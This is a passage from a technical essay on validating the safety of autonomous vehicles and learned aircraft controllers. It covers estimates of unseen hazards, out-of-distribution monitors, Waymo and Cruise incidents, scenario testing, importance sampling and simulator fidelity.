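The rule also distinguishes Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, each developer has recorded about 1,000 surprises. If there are 100 equally common kinds, hardly any appears just once, so the rule estimates that almost no future surprises will be of a new kind. If there are 100,000, about 990 appear just once, so the estimate is 99%. The difference shows long before a billion miles, since the first 30 surprises have a 99% chance of including a repeat with 100 kinds and less than a 1% chance with 100,000.

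The estimate can be rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable mix of kinds, the rule's mean squared error is about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, the typical error in that case is 0.8 percentage points, twice the 0.4% estimate. A developer who wants a firm bound can freeze the list and collect fresh data. If 3,000 further situations contain nothing new, the zero-failure bound puts the chance of a new kind below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

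Both calculations assume independent observations from the same operational profile. If three cars reach the same closed lane on one night, they will log it three times. The closure then no longer counts as a kind of condition seen only once, so the estimate of unseen conditions falls, although the fleet has met only one closure.

The answer also depends on how finely developers divide conditions into categories. A fleet may have logged thousands of "construction zones" but only one "freeway lane closed by cones at night beyond a bend". Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only make coverage look better. When they finely divided the conditions of use in movement data from wearable sensors, about 95% of use fell into conditions with fewer than five examples. Traffic may be more or less varied, but a developer who reports good coverage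 has to justify the categories. The rule also ignores severity, so a new kind of litter counts the same as a new condition in which the car could hit a child.

A related calculation gives the amount of driving needed to encounter every type of traffic scenario. It is based on the coupon collector's problem of how many random packets someone must buy to complete a set. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) add one imaginary undiscovered type to a list of scenarios, give it a chosen probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared.

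| Probability of the undiscovered type | Recorded scenarios needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 to 334,000 |

These are again the zero-failure numbers, calculated as 3 divided by the probability. They rise if the known list contains many rare types, because the collector has to draw all of those too. One list with fifteen such types raised the number in the first row from 3,000 to 46,000.

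For Koopman's car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, a developer would need to drive 300 billion miles to be 95% sure of encountering one particular kind. To be 95% sure of encountering them all, the developer would need about 1.45 trillion miles, roughly half of what Americans drive in a year.

A coupon-collector result can be correct even when most future surprises will be of kinds not yet recorded. Suppose each kind makes up only 0.001% of surprises. After recording 1,000 surprises, a developer could correctly state, with 95% confidence, that the record includes any given kind that makes up at least 0.3% of surprises. But no kind is that common, and 99% of future surprises will still be new. A safety case that uses the coupon-collector figure should also give the Good-Turing estimate of the share of future surprises that will be new.

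Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to drone footage of traffic on German motorways. They trained a network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes into categories. To rule out a missing type with a probability of one in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories, but about 30,000 with 128 and 36,000 with 253. Whether the recordings suffice therefore depends on how many categories the engineers choose. The team had also balanced the data so that lane changes were as common as staying in lane, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic. Hauer and colleagues also warn that someone who keeps collecting data in the flatlands is unlikely to find the scenarios of the mountains, however much data they collect.

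### Knowing when the system is outside

If the list of hazardous conditions cannot be complete, the system has to recognise hazards that are not on it. Sensors can check some limits directly, such as speed, rainfall or position on a map. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that if a car crosses a limit unnoticed, it may go on driving normally, but it may not be able to bring itself to a safe stop if a part then fails. A car near the limit may cross back and forth many times.

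*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three checks on a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. An ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the declared ranges. An out-of-distribution monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation and similar properties with those of the training images. A model-scope monitor checks the network's internal workings for signs of a mistake. This third monitor is necessary because an image's familiarity does not determine whether the network is right about it.

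Even in this simple problem, with six position and attitude limits, the team had trouble with the boundary of the operating domain. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside the declared ranges, so they discarded the rest. The domain also excluded fog and rain, but the images came without weather records, so the ODD monitor could not check for either.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested how well eight detectors could spot changes that nobody had described, using a network that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. The table lists five of the nine kinds of fault introduced, with the detector that best distinguished faulty moments from normal ones.

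| Fault | Chance that a faulty moment scores higher than a normal one (50% is guessing) | Normal moments flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | 99.9% | 0% |
| Altered motion after every action | 93% | 17% |
| The same alteration, arriving gradually | 87% | 49% |
| Delayed sensor readings | 70% | 85% |
| Altered motion after main-engine firings only | 64% | 88% |

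The detectors did well when the readings themselves were unusual and badly when the craft responded to commands in unusual ways. This is a problem for the pitch network because ice on the wings can change the elevator's effect while leaving all six of the network's inputs within their usual ranges.

Detection was also slow. On the gradual change, the detector in the table, which had a cautious alarm threshold, took an average of 326 of the 334 steps remaining in the run, so it often never raised the alarm. The fastest detector took 81 steps, or 1.6 seconds at the pitch network's fifty readings a second. An aircraft at its fastest permitted descent loses about 160 feet in that time. Mittag and colleagues used one simple simulated task, and detectors built for a particular aircraft may do better.

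On a driving task, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a smaller drop in performance. When the designers did not know in advance what form the change would take, the detector's chance of ranking an abnormal moment above a normal one fell from 95% to 89.5%, and the detection delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4.

False alarms limit the use of these detectors in service. *RAPT* (2026) compares detectors on a humanoid robot and allows each a false alarm in only 0.5% of runs. Several that separate normal from abnormal fairly well overall miss many anomalies under that limit. Even that rate is high for a large fleet. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so false alarms in 0.5% of them would send its remote agents 2,500 needless requests a week, or about 15 an hour. Koopman regards remote help as essential to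 handling surprises, but he warns that the car has to detect when it needs help, and that learned systems tend to be overconfident in the situations least familiar to them.

Conditions can also change while every reading stays inside the declared limits. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, observe that the driving environment keeps changing after the design is finished, and that a growing number of automated vehicles may alter the traffic. To catch these changes, developers could recalculate the Good-Turing estimate every month from recent driving, since a rise would mean that vehicles were meeting unfamiliar conditions more often.

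### Five failures on real roads

Waymo's freeway service is a fair test of the narrow-and-widen approach. Waymo opened freeways to a limited group of riders in mid-November 2025, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo paused the service, recalled all 3,871 of its cars, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July.

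On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo, which says the Highway 101 closures involved no injuries or collisions, then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

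Closed lanes are a foreseeable hazard. Waymo had described more than a dozen incursions into them in its June recall report, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The closures were also visible. A passenger whose car drove through one in May described construction signs, lights and police in the distance to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

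In the recall filing, Waymo said its cars may have failed to recognise the zones or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would help with the first cause, but it would do little for a car that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else.

Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, and it issued another recall, of more than 3,000 vehicles, over software that let them drive into standing water (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Floods are easy to foresee but harder to detect, because a camera can show water but not its depth. A company can still follow flood warnings and keep its cars away.

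In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Traffic law covers this situation, and school buses are painted yellow so that drivers notice them. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district had tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop. He suspects that unwanted behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end networks because engineers have to guess which new data will change it. If he is right, his example of a car with 100 kinds of surprise is too optimistic, since it assumes that every fix works.

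In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Her legs were in view of one of the cameras throughout. Pulling over was a safety response meant to clear the lane after a minor crash, but here it injured her further. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this response.

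| Condition | Foreseeable? | Listed beforehand? | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Yes | Yes, by June 2026 at the latest | Yes, from cones, signs and lights |
| Police holding back traffic | Yes | Not publicly known | Yes, from the patrol cars |
| Flooded street | Yes | Not publicly known | Partly, since depth is hard to judge |
| School bus with its stop arm out | Yes | Yes, in traffic law | Yes |
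| Person under the car after a collision | Yes, though the sequence that led to it was unusual | Evidently not for the pull-over manoeuvre | Partly, from one camera |

Only the Cruise crash resembles the rare combinations of the heavy tail. In the other cases the cars mishandled familiar driving conditions that would be easy to list, and in two of them a known fault remained after an attempt to fix it. This suggests that a complete list of hazardous conditions would have prevented fewer of these failures than a reliable way to fix faults. It doesn't refute Koopman, because recalls and regulators' orders mostly follow repeated failures, and a surprise that happens once and hurts nobody will rarely lead to either.

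### Data that would measure the tail

Waymo may already hold enough data to test the heavy-tail argument. At one surprise per million miles, its 271 million driverless miles would contain about 271 surprises. If these came from 100 equally common kinds, about 18 would be the only one of their kind, compared with nearly all of them if there were 100,000 kinds. The real proportion probably lies between those figures, and Waymo could use it to estimate how much of the remaining risk more driving and fixing could remove.

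The result would be weak evidence if Waymo chose the categories after looking at the data. An outside body would have to set them beforehand, and the log would have to include near misses and requests for remote help as well as crashes, and rate the severity of each. It would also have to record whether each kind of failure recurred after it was fixed, and at what rate per mile in the relevant conditions. A company that publishes a crash forecast before expanding could also predict how many new kinds of surprise it will encounter in the first million miles.

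Detectors need a similar test, using real, unexpected conditions that their designers have never seen and a false-alarm rate low enough for service. No such log exists for learned aircraft controllers. A manufacturer could start one by flying the network with a guard that can take control and recording every takeover, including those on flights that ended normally.

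## Whether scenario tests and simulation can stand in for real operation

Near misses and guard takeovers are rare, so records of them accumulate slowly. Developers therefore stage dangerous conditions on a test track or in a simulator, where another car can cut in sharply a thousand times in a day. Regulators then have to decide how much those tests should count towards a claim about how the car performs on the road.

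### Coverage and failure rates

In mile-based testing, a vehicle drives ordinary routes, real or simulated, and meets each kind of situation about as often as it will in service. In scenario-based testing, engineers list kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, and choose versions of each, usually difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues compare mile-based testing to random testing of software, which assessors use to decide whether a finished product is good enough. They compare scenario-based testing to partition testing, in which engineers divide the possible inputs into groups and try some from each, mainly to find faults.

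To get a failure rate from scenario tests, they weight each type of scenario by its frequency, much as Popov does with driving conditions:

θ = θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ + … + θₙPₙ

Here Pᵢ is the share of real scenarios that belong to type i, and θᵢ is the chance of failing one of them. Full coverage shows only that testers tried every type. Suppose two cars each handle 99 of 100 types perfectly. The first always fails when a mattress lies in the road, which happens in one scenario in 100,000. The second always fails when it turns left across traffic, which happens in one in 50. Both score 99%, but the second car fails 2,000 times as often.

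A test score may also differ from θᵢ for a single type. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town. It collided in 2.56% of the unprotected left turns. The team deliberately oversampled risky cases, so that figure overstates the chance of a crash in an ordinary left turn. They treat this part of their assessment as a driving test, in which one collision means failing the skill, and Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. They do not derive a crash rate from it.

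Coverage also depends on how finely testers divide the conditions, as the study of German motorway scenes found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) adds that counting failures without checking for near-identical scenarios biases the result.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles relies on a list of scenarios that manufacturers may run on the road, on a track or in a simulator. Popov considers it unclear what safety claim such tests support, and with what confidence.

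### Which method finds more faults

Zhao and colleagues show that neither method is always better, even for finding faults. In their simplest model, a vehicle has one fault that causes failure in a fraction q of real scenarios, and developers remove it completely if any test exposes it. After t random tests, the probability that the fault remains undetected is (1 − q)ᵗ.

Suppose a fault causes a failure in one in 10,000 random tests on average, and the budget is 10,000 tests. Random testing misses the fault 37% of the time. Scenario-based testing instead divides the budget equally among 100 scenario types, with 100 tests each. If the fault affects only one type, the chance of missing it depends on how common that type is in real operation.

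| Share of real scenarios in the affected type | Chance that one test of that type exposes the fault | Chance that all 100 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 1% | 37% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 95% |

Random testing would give the rarest of these types about ten tests and the most common about 2,000. Dividing the tests equally among the types therefore helps when the fault is in a rare type but wastes effort when it is in a common one. If the fault can appear anywhere, scenario-based testing works better than random testing only if the chosen cases expose the fault more often than ordinary ones do.

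How difficult a scenario is does not reliably indicate where such faults lie. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Popov objects that scenario-based testing assumes, without justification, that a vehicle that handles difficult cases needs no testing on easy ones. Waymo's recall over school buses suggests that he is right.

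### Oversampling dangerous cut-ins

Importance sampling lets engineers test mostly dangerous cases and still estimate a failure rate, provided that they know how much more or less likely each case is in testing than in real operation. They draw cases from a distribution q(x) that favours dangerous ones, and multiply each result by the weight p(x) ÷ q(x), where p(x) is the case's probability in real operation.

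Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, leaving hardly any gap. A driving policy crashes in 2% of tight cut-ins and in no others, so it crashes in two of every 100,000 cut-ins. If engineers simulate 10,000 cut-ins in their natural proportions, they get about ten tight ones and have an 82% chance of seeing no crash. If they make half of the 10,000 tight, they can expect about 100 crashes.

| | Tight cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
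|---|---|---|
| Share of real cut-ins | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of simulated cut-ins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Simulated runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected crashes | 100 | 0 |
| Crashes after weighting | 0.2 | 0 |

Dividing 0.2 by 10,000 runs gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, the correct rate. If engineers sampled scenarios in their natural proportions, they would need five million runs to see 100 crashes.

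The simulation cannot check the 0.001 in the first row. If three real cut-ins in 1,000 are tight, the true crash rate is 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the engineers will still calculate 2 × 10⁻⁵ however many simulations they run. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public driving dataset to learn the natural distribution. A dataset of that size would contain about twelve cut-ins of a kind that occurs once per thousand. A count of twelve is compatible with a true frequency of 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand, so the crash rate would be uncertain by the same proportion.

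The engineers may also be wrong about which cases are dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, which raises the true rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵. The 5,000 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of containing no such crash, so the test will usually miss a third of the risk. If one such crash does appear, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate elevenfold. This weakness matters for learned controllers because they may fail in situations that no engineer would consider dangerous.

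Whole drives are harder to reweight than single cut-ins, because the weight multiplies one factor for each action whose probability the engineers changed. If their model of other drivers is 20% wrong for each of ten such actions, all in the same direction, the final weight is wrong by a factor of about six. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the main challenge is choosing a good sampling distribution, particularly when a scenario has many parameters.

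Liu and colleagues limit the problem by altering only one vehicle at a time. At each moment, they score each nearby vehicle by multiplying the probability of each manoeuvre it could make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, then adding the results. They alter the vehicle with the highest score. To estimate the chance of a crash, they use a model of human driving in place of the system under test. The search therefore concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers, which may not be the situations where a learned driver is weak.

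### What faster testing has achieved

In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they could speed up safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They trained the surrounding vehicles to drive adversarially against the car under test, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so that dangerous ones dominated. At the top of that range, 2,750 simulated miles would be equivalent to 275 million.

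The work on Autoware extends this approach from attacks on a car to an estimate for a simulated town. The simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the team adjusted how often each type of human error occurs until the simulated crashes matched real crash statistics. Simulated human traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. That agreement comes partly from the tuning, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

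Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the estimate took about 3,500 test runs and 936 hours of computing. The testing also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, which the developers fixed. Importance sampling is hardly needed at this crash rate, since ordinary simulation would show about ten crashes in 3,300 miles. A harder test would be to estimate the crash rate of a system that crashes as rarely as human drivers do, about once in 330,000 miles.

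A test on a commercial system gives better evidence about the search for rare failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle cutting in front of a self-driving truck and added random errors to the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs. A program that learned by trial and error which position errors cause crashes caused a crash in 94.6% of its 300 runs, though the crashes were very similar. A second program, which learned to generate plausible but dangerous errors, caused nine crashes in 300 runs. The truck could have avoided five of them by braking within its limits.

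Those percentages measure how well the programs search, not how often the truck crashes. The ordinary runs do show, at 95% confidence, that the truck crashes in less than 0.15% of cut-ins, but only under the assumed position errors. Warner and colleagues regard their error model as an upper limit on what a sensor that meets its specification would produce. However, the model draws each moment's error separately, whereas real perception errors often persist, as with the grey sofa. A small error that lasts two seconds may be more dangerous than larger ones that average out, so the model may not give an upper limit on crash risk.

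Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose gusts push an aircraft controlled by the pitch network 20 feet below the glide path on one approach in 100. One in 100 of those approaches reaches 40 feet below, and one in 100 of these lands short of the runway. The probability of landing short is then one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to measure it within about 10%. Three stages of 30,000 runs each would be about as precise if the runs within each stage were independent, but in practice they are correlated, so engineers need more.

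A staged search saves simulation runs only if disasters develop through near misses. If the network commands full nose-down on an otherwise normal approach, the search has no near misses to guide it and may never find the failure.

### Measuring how faithful a simulator is

Researchers measure simulator fidelity by comparing real and simulated sensor data, the system's responses to each, or the overall distributions. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure closer to the safety claim. A simulator passes if, at a chosen confidence level, the failure rates estimated from simulation and from real tests differ by no more than a chosen amount.

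In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, which just meets the 95% requirement. They then simulate 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%.

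That narrow interval describes the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with any rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and more simulation does not change that. The method is also of little use for crashes. If 500 road scenarios and 50,000 simulated ones produce no crashes, the results agree perfectly even if the simulator omits whatever causes crashes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and would add evidence about the simulator's physics and the quality of its development. They also note that the measure should treat false crashes and missed crashes in the simulator differently, because false crashes waste time while missed ones can lead to deaths.

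Controllers that show no safety violations in simulation can still behave differently from one another on hardware. Curcio and colleagues verified their policies with 99% confidence that at most 1% of simulated runs would break a safety rule. Two of their policies for balancing a pole on a cart showed no violations in simulation. On the real cart, starting 10 centimetres from the target, the policy trained with artificial noise in its readings and commands settled in about one second, while the other took fifteen.

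Both policies worked. The final policies for a real drone also worked, even in the wind from a large fan. Earlier policies, verified only for the small starting region, did worse. One failed to balance the pole, and neither of the two drone policies finished the course in a second, more detailed simulator. The controller with a mathematical proof failed on the real drone in the fan's wind. The proof did not cover this failure because it assumed a simple model of the drone that left out such wind.

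### The developers' case

Many developers use simulators for the more modest purpose of deciding whether a new version is better than the old one. They reconstruct scenes from recorded drives and run the new software in them. Because the real outcome of each drive was recorded, they can check the simulator scene by scene.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for this approach. The Nvidia-led team measured how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, using 138 real episodes, a simulated copy of each, and 781 other simulated episodes. If the 138 copies are easier than the other simulated episodes, the real average is probably too favourable, and the method corrects it. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, so the combined data gave an average as precise as 807 real episodes would have.

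The benefit of simulation depends on that correlation, ρ. Even with unlimited simulation, each real test is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) real tests without simulation, which is 100 at a correlation of 0.995 but only 1.6 at 0.6. When Luo and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and simulation added almost nothing. A correction learned from 50 of the 200 real tests raised the correlation to 0.62.

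Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found the same pattern with a robot arm that picks up objects. Simulation saved over a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.72, and none when the correlation was −0.05. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same statistical method to finer handling tasks. The paired trials keep a developer from trusting a poor simulator by showing how little it predicts.

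Comparing two versions of a controller is easier than measuring how often either one fails, because errors that affect both equally cancel out. If a simulator shows only two-thirds of the near misses that would happen on the road for both versions, the ratio between their near-miss rates stays correct. Running both versions in the same scenes also removes much of the noise. Suppose both fail in 50 of 10,000 scenes, only the old version fails in another 45, and only the new one fails in another 15. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 45 to 15 less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

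The simulator's errors cancel only if they affect both versions equally. If the new network relies more on fine texture, and the simulator renders texture more cleanly than a wet camera lens does, the new version will look better than it is. A better average can also hide the 15 new failures, any of which might be serious.

Even so, this evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed. In the earlier example of a retrained network, an assessor who was 99% confident that the new version was no worse needed almost 90% fewer clean miles than one who was 80% confident. Good comparisons in simulation could justify some of that increase in confidence.

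### Which claims simulation supports

| Claim | Is simulation enough? | Real evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system fails in this particular situation | Nearly | A track test that reproduces the failure |
| The new version is better than the old one in recorded scenes | Usually | Paired tests showing that the simulator treats both versions alike |
| The average safety margin is at least a given size | Where correlation is high | A hundred or more paired tests in each condition |
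| The system crashes less than once in a million cut-ins | No | Measured frequencies of dangerous cut-ins, and proof that the simulator rarely misses a crash |
| A catastrophic failure happens less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour | No | More paired flying than anyone could do |

Luo and colleagues limit their own claim to averages, and say that rare extremes and known failures need separate work. Paired tests cannot easily extend the method to crashes. Every real crash either happens in the matching simulation or does not, so

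real crash rate ≤ simulated crash rate + rate of crashes that the simulator misses.

To show with random pairs of simulated and real tests that the simulator misses a crash less than once in a million tests, engineers need three million pairs with no missed crash. Three million real tests without a crash would show that the crash rate itself is below one in a million, without a simulator.

Choosing dangerous scenarios for the paired tests makes the task manageable. If one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, engineers could stage 3,000 tight cut-ins on a track with a soft dummy car and repeat each in the simulator. If the simulator misses no crash, then with 95% confidence its miss rate in tight cut-ins is below 0.1%, and those misses add less than one in a million to the crash rate over all cut-ins. This assumes that the simulator misses nothing in ordinary cut-ins, which a robotaxi company can check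 by replaying its driving logs. It also assumes that the staged cut-ins resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) stresses that the behaviour of other road users and the mix of scenes must both be realistic.

For the result to convince a regulator, an independent body should choose the cases and record the simulator's predictions before the track tests. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where simulation and reality differ most, which the independent body could do in a second round. Nobody has published such a programme for a commercial driving system. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla on their track, but had the resources to test only two driving skills.

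A manufacturer could pair simulated and real crosswind landings for the pitch network in the same way, starting at a safe height and working down. It could not do this for the conditions that matter most, such as severe icing or a violent downdraught just above the runway, because flying in them on purpose would endanger the crew.
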